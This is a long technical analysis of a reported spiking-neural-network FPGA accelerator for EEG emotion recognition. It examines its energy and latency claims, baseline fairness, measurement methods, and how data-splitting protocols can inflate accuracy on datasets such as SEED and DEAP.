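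Reading the weights from memory can take far more energy than the arithmetic. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing spiking versions of transformers (the type of network behind chatbots), assumes 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition, 0.9 for an addition alone, and 3.12 for each bit read from a 16-megabyte cache. At that rate, reading one 32-bit weight takes about 100 picojoules. The table applies these figures to a neuron with 1,000 inputs.

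| Operations | Arithmetic (nanojoules) | Reading weights (nanojoules) | Total (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add for every input | 4.6 | 99.8 | 104 |
| Add for every input | 0.9 | 99.8 | 101 |
| Add only for the 35% of inputs that spike | 0.3 | 34.9 | 35 |

Removing the multiplications saves less than 4% of the energy in this example, while skipping the silent inputs saves about two-thirds. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites earlier studies that also concluded that spiking networks on digital hardware benefit mainly from having few spikes. The small memories inside an FPGA use less energy per read than a large cache, so arithmetic would account for a larger share of the energy there than in the table.

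Accelerators for ordinary networks also reduce memory access. *Sustainable AI* (2025) notes that they typically keep a value close by and use it in several operations in a row. This works well for convolutional networks such as EEGNet, which apply the same weights repeatedly.

Spiking networks also have a memory overhead, because they must store each neuron's potential between time steps. Eissa, Stuijk and colleagues (2025) warn in *STEMS* that this can cancel out the networks' advantage. The researchers cut energy use by up to a factor of five on two vision tasks by reordering the work to move less data. In the *STEP* comparison, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for computation than an ordinary transformer with low-precision numbers, but more overall once memory was included.

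Single-spike encoding helps avoid wasted work. Each input spikes at most once per inference, so the hardware needs each of that input's weights at most once, provided no two neurons share a weight.

### Two clocks and a handshake

The Beijing accelerator is globally asynchronous and locally synchronous (GALS): each block has its own clock, and the blocks exchange data without a shared one. According to Neuroscience News, one block handles tensor operations (arithmetic on grids of numbers) and generates the spikes, and the other runs the layers of the spiking network. Separating them makes sense because the first block's work is regular and predictable, while the second has work only when spikes arrive.

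Two independent clocks drift relative to each other, so a signal from one block can change just as a flip-flop in the other is reading it. The flip-flop may then hover briefly between 0 and 1, a problem called metastability. The usual remedy is to pass the signal through two flip-flops in a row, which gives the first one a full clock cycle to settle.

The Beijing blocks coordinate their transfers with a request-and-acknowledge handshake. Workcraft's *Asynchronous design for analogue electronics* (2016) describes two types, four-phase and two-phase. If the accelerator uses the four-phase type, it could transfer a spike from neuron 12 like this:

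1. The sending block puts the number 12 on the data wires and holds it there.
2. It raises the request wire from 0 to 1.
3. The receiving block detects the request on its own clock, copies the number and raises the acknowledge wire.
4. The sending block detects the acknowledgement and lowers the request wire. It can now change the data.
5. The receiving block detects that change and lowers the acknowledge wire, which leaves both blocks ready for the next spike.

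Only the request and acknowledge wires need the pairs of flip-flops, because the data wires are already steady when the request arrives. This arrangement is known as bundled data (Sparsø, 2020). If the receiving block is busy, it delays its acknowledgement and the sending block waits, so no spike is lost.

A signal takes about two ticks to pass through each pair of flip-flops, and the four-phase handshake has four such crossings, so one transfer takes about eight ticks, or 80 nanoseconds at 100 megahertz. An inference lasts about 1,800 ticks, long enough for at most 225 transfers in a row. In the two-phase version, any change on the request wire signals new data, so the wires don't have to return to 0 and a transfer takes about half as long. Even then, sending thousands of spikes one at a time would take longer than 18 microseconds. The Beijing design must therefore send fewer spikes than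 that, send several per handshake, or use a queue that one block can fill while the other empties it.

### How a processing element stays idle

A processing element is a small circuit that updates one neuron or a group of neurons. Clock-driven hardware, such as the FPGA accelerator in *Efficient spiking convolutional neural networks accelerator with multi-structure compatibility* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), updates its neurons at every time step. The processing elements in the Beijing system update neurons only when a spike arrives.

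Lee, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware–Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs*, built a system of this general kind on the same Zynq-7020. It recognises handwritten digits and also encodes information in the time of a neuron's first spike. A router receives each spike, and a table records which neurons it should reach. In a typical event-driven design, the element responsible for one of those neurons then reads the weight for that connection, adds it to the stored potential and sends out a spike if the result has reached the threshold. The element then stays idle, with its stored values unchanged, until the next spike arrives.

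The number of idle elements depends on how the neurons are connected. In a convolutional layer, a spike reaches only a few nearby neurons. In a fully connected layer, it reaches all of them, so every element is active whenever a spike arrives and can be idle only between spikes.

This approach also limits the choice of neuron. A leaky potential should fade at every step, but an idle element can't update it. The element can apply the missed decay when the next spike arrives, but this brings back a multiplication. With a leak factor of 0.9, for example, it would multiply the potential by 0.9³, or 0.729, after three steps. The three-input neuron from earlier has a different problem. Its last input arrived at step 6 and it fired at step 8, so an element that worked only when spikes arrived would miss the firing time. The Beijing network must use a neuron whose potential changes only when spikes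 arrive, keep an element active for some time afterwards, or correct for the gap in another way.

"Idle" can mean several things in a circuit. The simplest method holds the flip-flops' values but leaves the clock running, which saves only the power used by the data wires. Clock gating also stops the clock. Power gating disconnects the supply, which also removes most of the leakage, but the circuit loses any values not stored elsewhere. *Always-On Sub-Microwatt Spiking Neural Network Based on Spike-Driven Clock- and Power-Gating* describes a custom chip in which arriving spikes control both kinds of gating. The Neuroscience News description of the Beijing elements fits any of these methods.

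Some designers remove the clock from the neuron. In *Digital self-timed neuron design for Spiking Neuron Networks*, Du presents two circuits that generate their own timing pulses when they have weights to add. Estimates from design software put their energy use at 0.055 and 0.23 picojoules per spike in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process.

### What event-driven hardware costs

Spikes arrive irregularly, so designers need queues to hold them during busy periods. If a queue fills up, the circuit has to discard spikes or make the sender wait. When Lee and colleagues deliberately dropped a quarter of the input spikes, accuracy fell from 87.40% to 86.31%. It fell to 82.38% when they dropped half and to 69.74% when they dropped three-quarters. The network may have tolerated so many losses because it used 15 output neurons for each digit.

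Each spike must also carry the address of the neuron that sent it. With 1,000 neurons, an address takes 10 bits, so 350 spikes require 3,500 bits. A clock-driven design could send one bit per neuron at every step, or 10,000 bits over ten steps. Sending only the spikes takes fewer bits here, but that advantage could disappear if runs were shorter or neurons spiked repeatedly.

Irregular spikes also make memory harder to organise. Jin and colleagues note that each memory block on an FPGA has only two ports, so it can serve two requests per tick. If eight processing elements need weights from the same block, they wait up to four ticks. Spreading the weights across several blocks works well when designers know the order of the requests, but spikes are less predictable, and several may still need the same block at once. An earlier design, SyncNN, avoids this by reorganising the spiking network's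 work into a regular, clocked sequence.

### Evidence from NosralC

The energy figure for the Beijing system doesn't show how much the separate clocks contribute, but a study of another system isolates the effect of this kind of change. In *Asynchronous Network-on-Chip Architecture for Neuromorphic Processor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed NosralC, a communication network for a spiking processor with many cores. The routers that direct messages between cores use clocks, but the links between routers use handshakes. They compared NosralC with a fully synchronous version that did the same job, using a spiking network with 1,000 neurons in its main layer.

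| Test data | Static power (milliwatts) | Dynamic power (milliwatts) | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (FSDD) | 165.0 → 96.7 | 21.4 → 19.8 | 37.5% |
| Spoken digits (NTI-DIGITS) | 165.0 → 96.7 | 19.7 → 16.3 | 38.8% |
| Hand gestures (DVS128 Gesture) | 165.0 → 96.6 | 18.8 → 17.9 | 37.7% |
| Handwritten digits (NMNIST) | 166.0 → 96.9 | 24.8 → 19.7 | 38.9% |

Almost all the saving is in static power, which normally means leakage. Dynamic power, which comes from switching, fell by only 4.5% to 20.6%. This is surprising, because handshakes should mainly reduce switching, and NosralC contains slightly more circuitry that could leak. The researchers may have counted the power of a clock running without any data traffic as static. If so, the results support the usual argument for GALS. If the figures do represent leakage, the saving must have another cause and would be a poor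 guide to what separate clocks could achieve elsewhere.

NosralC needed only 5.7% more lookup tables and 2.6% more flip-flops, and it handled 0.8% to 2.4% fewer messages per clock cycle. Its average delay fell by 5.5% to 8.0%. The Beijing accelerator's savings and overhead could be quite different, because it has one boundary between two clock domains, while NosralC has handshakes throughout its network. NosralC also uses more than ten times as many lookup tables as the Zynq-7020 contains.

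Tests on manufactured chips suggest a smaller overall benefit. Tsinghua University's *Asynchronous reconfigurable CNN design* compares asynchronous and synchronous accelerators for convolutional networks. The asynchronous version's computing array used 30% less power, but the whole accelerator performed only about 12% more operations per unit of energy.

### What an FPGA can show

FPGAs are built for clocked circuits. The Zynq-7020 has two flip-flops for every lookup table and dedicated networks for clock signals, and its design software checks timing against those clocks. A circuit with no clock needs carefully matched delays so that each request arrives after its data, and these are hard to guarantee when design software routes the wires. Yang and colleagues name delay matching and the shortage of suitable design tools as obstacles, and they kept the asynchronous part of NosralC small so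 that they could use existing tools. GALS also suits an FPGA because the work inside each block is still clocked.

An FPGA prototype can show that the handshake works, how many ticks an inference takes and how often the processing elements are active. It can't show how much power a custom chip would save by disconnecting the supply to individual processing elements, or by using smaller clock networks, since the FPGA's clock networks are already in place. The team could measure the effect of the two clock domains on the FPGA by running the same network on a single-clock version of the accelerator.

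### Logic, memory and number format

Neuroscience News does not report how much logic or memory the Beijing design uses, or its number format. The digit classifier that Lee and colleagues built on the same chip used all 140 memory blocks, but only 27% of the lookup tables, 9% of the flip-flops and 17 of the 220 multiplication blocks. This suggests that memory is likely to run out first.

Those 140 blocks hold about 5.2 million bits, enough for roughly 160,000 weights at 32 bits or 645,000 at 8 bits. That would leave no space for potentials, queues or connection tables. A network the size of ELAI-SGCN, which has about 60,000 adjustable numbers, would fill 37% of the memory at 32 bits and 9% at 8 bits. The Beijing network probably has to fit within similar limits, because fetching weights from a separate memory chip would use much more time and energy.

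The number format affects speed as well as memory. Jin and colleagues report that adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers typically takes three to five ticks on a Xilinx FPGA, and each addition to a running total has to wait for the previous one. They worked around this by keeping four partial totals and combining them at the end. They needed floating-point precision because their system also learns on the device, and rounding errors build up during learning. Designs that only run a trained network often use whole numbers or 4-bit weights. The Beijing team avoided floating-point division, which would fit such a format, but their design may still use floating-point numbers elsewhere.

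## What do 18 microseconds and one-fortieth of the energy measure?

Average power is energy divided by time, so the Beijing system's 2.66 microjoules over 18 microseconds comes to about 148 milliwatts. If 2.66 microjoules is the 2.5% left after the 97.5% saving, EEGNet used about 106 microjoules per inference.

Neuroscience News reports that the system draws "only milliwatts of power". A circuit drawing 5 milliwatts for 18 microseconds would use 0.09 microjoules, far less than the reported energy. If the time and energy figures describe the same run, the system must draw far more than a few milliwatts while it computes. Its average power could be much lower, depending on how often it runs. The table leaves out the chip's idle power.

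| Inferences per second | Average power used for inference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 microwatts |
| 10 | 26.6 microwatts |
| 1,000 | 2.66 milliwatts |
| 55,556 (no pauses) | 148 milliwatts |

The system would have to classify EEG about 376 times a second to use even 1 milliwatt on average, and an emotion monitor needs to classify far less often than that. "Milliwatts" may therefore be a loose description of 148 milliwatts or refer to a different measurement.

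The 148-milliwatt figure also assumes that the system finishes one inference before it starts the next. The accelerator's two blocks could work on two inputs at once, like stages of an assembly line. If each inference took 18 microseconds but a result came out every 9, then at 2.66 microjoules per result the system would draw 296 milliwatts.

A power of 148 milliwatts is ordinary for a small FPGA design. *SaleNet* (2022), which describes a conventional network that judges attention from EEG, lists an earlier FPGA emotion classifier, also a conventional network, that drew 0.15 watts. The Beijing system's low energy per inference therefore seems to come mainly from finishing quickly.

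### Where the timer starts

Eighteen microseconds is only 1,800 clock ticks, which limits how much work the figure can include. If the system classifies one second of SEED data, with 62 electrodes sampled 200 times per second, it has to read 12,400 values, which would take 124 microseconds at one per tick. A standard fast Fourier transform for all 62 electrodes needs about 250,000 multiplications, or about 140 per tick to finish in 18 microseconds. This is barely possible with the Zynq-7020's 220 multiplication blocks, and the circuit would still have to calculate logarithms for the entropy and run the network.

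The timer more likely starts when the entropy features are ready. The measured time may include the gate and the spike encoding, since the accelerator generates the spikes itself.

Moving data can take longer than computing with it. In *Keeping Inference in the Radio*, Sánchez, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) built a spiking network on an FPGA that recognises activities such as walking and waving from reflected radio signals. Each inference took 206 microseconds in the programmable logic. When the researchers sent the data through the chip's processor cores, the transfer and software added 225 microseconds. A program on the Zynq-7020's processor cores might likewise receive the emotion label well after the 18 microseconds have passed.

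A finished device could avoid much of this delay by processing the signal while it records. The hardware that Sánchez and colleagues built would take about 2 microseconds to process each new slice of a live signal. Slices arrive every 8.64 milliseconds, so the label would be ready about 2 microseconds after the last one. The Beijing system could also calculate entropy slice by slice, leaving only the last slice and the network to process after the recording ends.

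### Computing time and response time

EEG takes far longer to record than to classify. *UDC-SNN* uses one-second windows, which are about 56,000 times as long as 18 microseconds. The *Local Spike Timing* study used three-second clips, which are about 167,000 times as long.

Suppose EEGNet takes 5 milliseconds per inference and both models use a one-second window. EEGNet's answer comes 1.005 seconds after the window opens, and DA-SNN's comes after 1.000018 seconds. DA-SNN therefore shortens the total wait by only about half a percent, although it computes nearly 280 times faster.

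In *UDC-SNN*, each one-second window overlaps the previous one by half, so the system can give an answer every half-second, but each answer still depends on a full second of EEG. Half a second after a person's brain activity changes, half of the latest window comes from before the change.

*SaleNet* uses a slower circuit because judging attention doesn't require an answer within a fraction of a second. Based on the reported workload and speed, each inference takes about 74 milliseconds, roughly 4,000 times as long as DA-SNN's, but someone wearing an attention monitor would hardly notice the delay.

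Speed is more useful for saving energy, because a circuit that finishes sooner can draw power for less time. Ansari and Wielgosz (2026) give an example in *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference*, using a spiking network that recognises handwritten digits. Their first circuit ran at 13.3 megahertz, drew 0.177 watts and took 1,024 microseconds per image. They then kept the same network but redesigned the part that picks the winning digit, which allowed a clock speed of 167 megahertz. Power rose to 0.336 watts, but the time fell to 82 microseconds, so the energy per image fell from about 181 microjoules to 28.

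### What the energy figure includes

The energy figure almost certainly leaves out the Zynq-7020's processor cores. They typically draw more than a watt when running, which would add at least 18 microjoules over 18 microseconds.

The Beijing figure of 148 milliwatts may also leave out static power, or leakage. Design software commonly estimates the chip's leakage at 100 milliwatts or slightly more, which would be most of that figure. If the figure includes leakage, the switching circuits must draw only a few tens of milliwatts.

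Including or excluding idle power can reverse the result of an energy comparison. Sánchez and colleagues compared their spiking network with a conventional network that had the same layout and the same input of zeros and ones. They measured only the power used above the idle level.

| | Spiking | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Time per inference (microseconds) | 206 | 89.6 |
| Power above idle (milliwatts) | 1.8 | 14.4 |
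| Energy above idle (microjoules) | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Idle power (milliwatts) | 33–50 | 54–60 |
| Energy including idle power (microjoules) | 7–11 | 6–7 |

The last row adds the idle power drawn during each inference. The spiking network uses 3.4 times less energy when idle power is excluded, but it loses this advantage when idle power is included, because it takes more than twice as long. The researchers had a good reason to exclude idle power, since it depends partly on where the design software places each circuit on the chip, but a battery has to supply that power too.

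Idle power matters even more between inferences. If the Zynq-7020 leaks 100 milliwatts, it uses 100,000 microjoules every second. Running DA-SNN once a second adds 2.66 microjoules, and running EEGNet instead adds 106. Replacing EEGNet with DA-SNN would then cut the chip's total energy use by about 0.1%. The fortyfold saving can noticeably reduce total energy use only on hardware that leaks very little or cuts its own power between inferences.

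The method of measurement adds more uncertainty. Most power meters are too slow for a run of 18 microseconds. The current monitor that Sánchez and colleagues used took longer to make one reading than the network took to run one inference, so they stored a test input on the chip and ran it repeatedly without pauses. Many other teams rely on design software, which estimates power from how often each wire is likely to switch. For the faster digit-recognition circuit, the software estimated 0.637 watts (52 microjoules) with its default assumptions and 0.336 watts (28 microjoules) with switching rates from a simulation. The Beijing figure could have come from a meter or from software.

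### How strong is the EEGNet baseline?

A weak baseline makes any new system look good. The digit-recognition circuit was about 1,000 times faster than Ansari and Wielgosz's first program for an ordinary processor, but only 3.4 times faster than a better-written program on the same processor. The better program also cut the processor's energy per image from 4.7 joules to 0.0136.

The team probably ran EEGNet, the baseline, on an FPGA too, because a laptop processor or graphics card draws far more power than EEGNet seems to have drawn. Neuroscience News reports that EEGNet took milliseconds. If it used 106 microjoules in 1 millisecond, it drew 106 milliwatts, and if it took 5 milliseconds, it drew 21 milliwatts. Using an FPGA for both systems would make the comparison fairer, because Jin and colleagues found that their spiking network used about a tenth as much energy per sample on an FPGA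 as on ordinary processors and graphics cards.

The same arithmetic implies that EEGNet drew less power than DA-SNN, assuming both figures include the same things. EEGNet used more energy because it ran for at least 56 times as long. It may have taken longer because it had more computation to do, or because its circuit did less in parallel.

EEGNet does a lot of computation on raw EEG. In its standard version, the first layer slides eight half-second filters along the recording from every electrode. For one second of SEED data, that takes 8 filters × 62 electrodes × 200 samples × 100 weights per filter, or about 9.9 million multiplications. The next layer combines the electrodes using 16 sets of weights, which takes another 0.2 million. If all 220 multiplication blocks on a Zynq-7020 were used on every clock cycle, these two layers would take about 0.46 milliseconds. With 20 blocks, they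 would take about 5 milliseconds.

Engineers can avoid most of this work. Standard EEGNet applies no nonlinear function between the two layers, so the order doesn't affect the result:

Σₑ *v*ₑ Σₖ *u*ₖ *x*ₑ(*t* − *k*) = Σₖ *u*ₖ Σₑ *v*ₑ *x*ₑ(*t* − *k*)

Here *x*ₑ is the signal from electrode *e*, *u*ₖ are the weights of a filter and *v*ₑ are the weights that combine the electrodes. On the left, the network filters 62 signals and then combines them, while on the right it combines them first, so it has only one signal to filter. With 16 combinations, combining first reduces the total from about 10.1 million multiplications to 0.52 million.

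If energy fell in proportion to the number of multiplications, EEGNet would use about 5.5 microjoules, only twice as much as DA-SNN. The real saving would probably be smaller, because some of the energy doesn't depend on that number. An EEGNet circuit with this shortcut would still be a much tougher baseline than one without it.

The two systems also take different inputs. EEGNet normally takes raw EEG, so its energy figure would include the work of finding patterns in the signal. DA-SNN takes entropy features, and its figure probably excludes the energy used to calculate them. At EEGNet's implied average of 10.5 picojoules per multiplication, the 250,000 multiplications in the Fourier transform would use about 2.7 microjoules. Including them would double DA-SNN's energy and reduce its advantage from a factor of 40 to 20. *SaleNet* addresses this problem by marking which systems in its comparison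 table work directly from the raw signal. The earlier emotion classifier has a separate feature extractor, so it does not work directly from the raw signal.

Number format could account for another part of the gap. *STEP* assumes 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition, which is typical for 32-bit floating-point numbers in an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process. With 8-bit whole numbers, the two operations take roughly a quarter of a picojoule. Conventional networks can often use the smaller format with little loss of accuracy. When Sánchez and colleagues converted their two conventional networks to 8-bit weights, each one's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the Beijing team ran EEGNet with floating-point numbers and DA-SNN with small whole numbers, an 8-bit EEGNet would narrow the gap considerably.

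### The dispute over energy estimates

Many papers on spiking networks calculate energy without measuring it. *UDC-SNN* uses the common method:

*E*(conventional) = *N* × *E*(multiply and add)

*E*(spiking) = *N* × *r* × *E*(add)

*N* is the number of operations in a conventional network with the same layout, and *r* is the average number of spikes per neuron in a complete run. The study reports 4.62 microjoules per emotion classification on this basis. Because *r* covers a complete run, the EEG model's firing rate of 0.47 includes all four time steps and is directly comparable with DA-SNN's 35%.

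With the usual values of 4.6 and 0.9 picojoules for these operations, a firing rate of 35% gives DA-SNN a roughly 15-fold energy saving over a conventional network of the same size. Using the reported halving of operations instead gives a saving of about 10-fold, and both estimates are below 40-fold.

Critics object that this method ignores the energy needed to fetch weights, deliver spikes and update neurons. Figures for real neuromorphic chips support them. The survey *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* lists the energy that several chips use each time a spike passes through a connection. It ranges from 12.7 picojoules on ODIN to 26 on IBM's TrueNorth, with Intel's Loihi at 23.6. These figures are 14 to 29 times the 0.9 picojoules in the usual estimate, so counting additions gives a poor estimate of a real chip's energy use. They don't show that spiking is less efficient,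 because the chips use different manufacturing processes and conventional chips have overheads of their own.

The usual energy values also favour spiking networks because they assume floating-point arithmetic. An 8-bit multiplication and addition together use less energy than the single floating-point addition in the estimate. A fair comparison would use the same small number format for both networks, since multiplication uses much less energy in that format.

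Memory makes the comparison stricter still. Suppose fetching a weight takes *M* picojoules and each input spikes *s* times per inference. A spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one only if:

*s* × (*M* + 0.9) < *M* + 4.6

If fetching weights took no energy, the spiking network would use less energy than the conventional one with up to five spikes per input. At 100 picojoules per weight, roughly the figure *STEP* uses for a large cache, it would use less only with 1.04 spikes or fewer. The limit would be even lower if the conventional network reused each weight several times. Sánchez and colleagues cite earlier hardware research that similarly concluded that spiking networks are more efficient than conventional ones only when they spike rarely.

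DA-SNN does well on this test, averaging 0.35 spikes per neuron. Even if memory access uses most of the energy, DA-SNN should need about a third as much as a conventional network of the same size that fetches each weight once. Many older spiking networks, with dozens or hundreds of spikes per neuron, would fail the test by a wide margin.

Spiking networks can also save energy without being especially sparse. In the radio experiment, the spiking circuit's power hardly changed with the amount of input activity. The researchers attribute its savings to simple additions, one-at-a-time processing and a small circuit. The spiking circuit used 4,529 lookup tables and no multiplication blocks, compared with 34,374 and 200 for the conventional network with the same input. The spiking network was about as accurate, at 94.7% against 93.6%.

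That experiment comes close to a fair test because both networks had the same layout and input, and ran on the same device at the same clock speed. But the researchers generated the two circuits with different software. The conventional network's software built many parallel multipliers, which an input of zeros and ones didn't need, while the spiking network's circuit processed spikes one at a time. Some of the 3.4-fold saving therefore comes from how the software built the circuits. The spiking network also had 6-bit weights, while the conventional one had 8-bit weights. A second conventional network, which took the original 16-bit signal instead of zeros and ones, used 7.6 times as much energy as the spiking network and was 1.2 percentage points more accurate.

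A comparison on emotion data gave a similar result. According to *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing*, Yan and colleagues converted a trained convolutional network into a spiking one that reached 91.43% accuracy on SEED. The spiking network used 13.8% of the original's energy, or about one-seventh.

These results suggest that spikes alone could plausibly cut DA-SNN's energy use by a factor of 3 to 8. Reaching a factor of 40 would then require a further factor of 5 to 13 from other sources. Separate clocks might contribute a little, since the largest saving Yang and colleagues measured for NosralC was a factor of 1.6. The prepared features, the size of the network, and differences in number format and circuit design are more likely explanations.

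The Beijing team could separate these causes by running a small conventional network on the same Zynq-7020, with the same entropy features and number format. Liu and colleagues' spiking model of EEG emotion data needed only about 360,000 operations, so a conventional network that takes prepared features could probably also be much smaller than EEGNet. If that network used 10 microjoules, spikes and the hardware built for them would account for a factor of about four of the 40-fold energy saving, and the features and smaller network would account for the remaining factor of ten.

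### Other designs on FPGAs

The Beijing system is fast compared with other recent FPGA designs, but its energy use stands out less. Where researchers did not report energy, the figure in the table is power multiplied by time.

| System | Task | Time per inference | Energy per inference | What the energy covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-SNN | Emotion from EEG features | 18 microseconds | 2.66 microjoules | Probably excludes processor cores and feature extraction |
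| Sánchez and colleagues | Activity from radio signals | 206 microseconds | 0.38 microjoules | Measured increase above idle power |
| Ansari and Wielgosz | Handwritten digits | 82 microseconds | 28 microjoules | Estimated total for the chip |
| *SaleNet* (conventional network) | Attention from raw EEG | 74 milliseconds | 8.1 millijoules | Reported design power |

The times mostly reflect how much each circuit does at once. The digit recogniser runs on an Artix-7, an entry-level FPGA, and needs 13,669 clock ticks per image. It spends 12,544 of them reading 784 pixels one at a time in each of 16 time steps, whether or not a pixel produces a spike. The designers chose this to avoid the hundreds of thousands of wires that a fully parallel version would need. A version that read eight pixels at a time could be several times faster with the same network.

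Adjusting for network size doesn't make the energy figures comparable either. The digit network has 50,816 connections and runs for 16 steps, so it could perform about 813,000 additions per image, at an average of 34 picojoules each. The radio network has 8,064 connections and runs for 200 steps, so it could perform 1.6 million additions, at about 0.24 picojoules each. Most of that 140-fold difference probably arises because the digit network's figure includes the whole chip's power, while the radio network's includes only the small increase when the network runs.

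## How accurate is it, and does the accuracy hold for new people?

DA-SNN is about as accurate on SEED as a spiking network from 2020, and its accuracy would probably be lower for people who had not supplied training data.

### The five datasets

In all five datasets, volunteers wore electrodes in a laboratory while they watched film clips or music videos. The table describes the versions that researchers commonly use.

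| Dataset | People | Electrodes | Stimuli | Categories | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 15 | 62 | 15 film clips of about four minutes, repeated in three sessions | Positive, neutral, negative | 33.3% |
| SEED-IV | 15 | 62 | 72 film clips over three sessions | Happy, sad, fearful, neutral | 25% |
| SEED-V | 16 | 62 | 45 film clips over three sessions | Happy, sad, fearful, disgusted, neutral | 20% |
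| DEAP | 32 | 32 | 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos | High or low valence, high or low arousal | 50% |
| DREAMER | 23 | 14 | 18 film clips | High or low valence, high or low arousal | 50% |

In the three SEED collections, the label comes from the clip, so everyone who watches a "sad" clip gets the label "sad". In DEAP and DREAMER, participants rated their own reactions on a numerical scale, which researchers usually split in the middle to get two categories.

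The last column assumes that every category is equally common. That holds for SEED, which has five clips per category, but people's ratings rarely divide so evenly. If 60% of the ratings in a dataset are "high", a program that always answers "high" scores 60% without looking at the EEG. For this reason, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting other measures alongside accuracy, such as Cohen's kappa. When the categories are equally common, kappa is:

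*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the score from guessing. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 96.85% on SEED gives a kappa of 0.95, while the same accuracy on a task with two equally common categories would give 0.94.

Neuroscience News highlights only the accuracy for SEED, which it gives as "up to" 96.85%. This could mean that SEED produced the highest of the five scores, or that this was the best of several results on SEED. The scores on SEED-IV and SEED-V would be a better measure of how well the system separates particular emotions, because SEED's three-way choice groups fear, sadness and disgust together as "negative".

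Accuracy can also vary widely between people even when the average is high. If the system classified every window correctly for 14 of SEED's 15 participants but only 52.75% of windows for the other, the average would still be 96.85%. The device would then be wrong almost half the time for a buyer who resembled that participant.

### An accuracy that spiking networks had already reached

In 2020, Luo and colleagues reported 96.67% accuracy on SEED with a spiking network and the same three categories. DA-SNN's score is 0.18 percentage points higher. One session of SEED contains about 3,400 one-second windows, so the difference is about six windows per session.

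Luo and colleagues got their best results from the variance of the signal, a measure of how widely the voltage swings. Variance depends on the signal's overall size, which DA-SNN's spectral entropy leaves out, yet the two features led to nearly the same score. SEED may contain several independent signs of emotion, or both networks may have benefited from some other difference between the recordings for different clips.

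The 2020 network scored much lower on DEAP than on SEED, with 74% for arousal, 78% for valence, 80% for dominance (how much in control a person feels) and 86.27% for liking. If the categories were equally common, the kappas would be between 0.48 and 0.73, compared with 0.95 on SEED. So a very high score on SEED is a poor guide to how a network will do on other recordings.

Yan and colleagues' converted network and ELAI-SGCN also scored above 90% on SEED, so DA-SNN's main advance is that it reaches this level of accuracy with less time and energy.

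### Three ways to separate training and test data

EEG researchers call one person's recording during one clip a trial. They cut each trial into many short windows and give every window the trial's label. They can then split the data into training and test sets in several ways.

In a random-window test, researchers shuffle all the windows and set some aside for testing. In a separate-trial test, they set aside whole trials, so the network has to classify a person's responses to clips that were left out of that person's training data. With SEED, researchers commonly train on each person's first nine clips and test on the last six. Both tests are usually subject-dependent, meaning the people in the test also supplied training data.

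A subject-independent test uses people whose data was not used to train the network. Researchers typically train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat this for each participant. For SEED, they train 15 networks, each on 14 people, and average the results.

*Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025), a review of the field's methods, found subject-dependent splits in 35.7% of the experiments it covered and subject-independent splits in 45.2%. Subject-independent splits are stricter, but some are much stronger tests than others. One study in the review trained on 30 people from DEAP and tested on only two. If one of those two had unusually clear EEG, the average accuracy would look good for reasons that had little to do with the network.

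Some researchers hold back a whole session for testing instead. This shows whether a network still works for the same person on another day, after the electrodes have been refitted. SEED is less suitable for this test because its participants watched the same 15 clips in every session.

A short description often leaves the protocol unclear. For example, "We used 80% of each person's data for training and 20% for testing" could describe either a random-window or a separate-trial test. *MSCGC-KAN* (2026), a paper on a conventional network for classifying emotions, describes its protocol briefly and clearly. For FACED, a dataset of 123 people, the researchers used 80 people for training, 20 for validation and 23 for testing. For SEED-VII, they divided each person's 20 trials per session into ten for training, five for validation and five for testing before cutting the trials into shorter samples.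 They state that the SEED-VII results don't represent performance on unseen people.

### How a random split inflates the score

In a hypothetical case, a person watches four clips that alternate between positive and negative. As the gel under one electrode dries, the contact gets noisier and the spectral entropy at that electrode slowly rises. The entropy is unrelated to the person's emotions.

| Clip | Label | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
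|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Negative | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Positive | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A simple classifier could find the training window with the closest entropy and copy its label. If a random split puts the third window of each clip in the test set, the classifier matches the window with entropy 0.72 to a training window at 0.71 or 0.73 and correctly labels it "negative", and it labels the other three test windows correctly too.

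If the researchers instead hold back one whole clip at a time, the same classifier gets all 16 windows wrong. For 0.72, the closest remaining value is 0.80, which is labelled "positive". The score drops to zero only because the labels alternate, and with the clips in a mixed order it would be closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Either way, the perfect score came from recognising the clip.

*CoupleFlow* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments that use EEG to identify which of two voices a person is listening to. Electrode contact, slow drifts, posture and gaze differ from trial to trial, while the correct answer stays the same throughout each trial. A decoder can therefore give the correct answer by recognising the trial, without detecting attention. Testing on the last 10% of each trial doesn't solve the problem, because the network has trained on the rest of that trial.

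*Modeling multiscale neural dynamics for EEG-based emotion recognition* reports 99.61% accuracy on DEAP with a random split, or about 75 errors in 19,200 windows. The researchers divided recordings of 32 people into these windows, 15 per trial, and shuffled them. If they used ten equal groups and tested on one at a time, then for each test window, an average of 12.6 of the other 14 windows from the same trial would have been in the training data. They acknowledge that their protocol is less strict than the alternatives and that the score applies only to this type of test.

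Shorter windows make the dataset look larger without adding independent evidence. *RGB-Style Input Representations for EEG* uses half-second windows, so a person who watched 40 one-minute clips in DEAP contributes about 4,800 windows, or about 120 per clip. The study keeps all the windows from a clip on the same side of the split to avoid inflating the results.

Even a subject-independent test can leak information from training. Everyone in SEED watched the same clips, so a network tested on a new person has already been trained on 14 other people's responses to those clips. It could learn how the brain responds to a bright scene or a loud soundtrack in a particular film. *CoupleFlow* treats this as a separate type of leakage and checks for it by comparing tests on new stories with tests on stories that also appear in training. The equivalent for emotion would be a test with new people and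 new clips.

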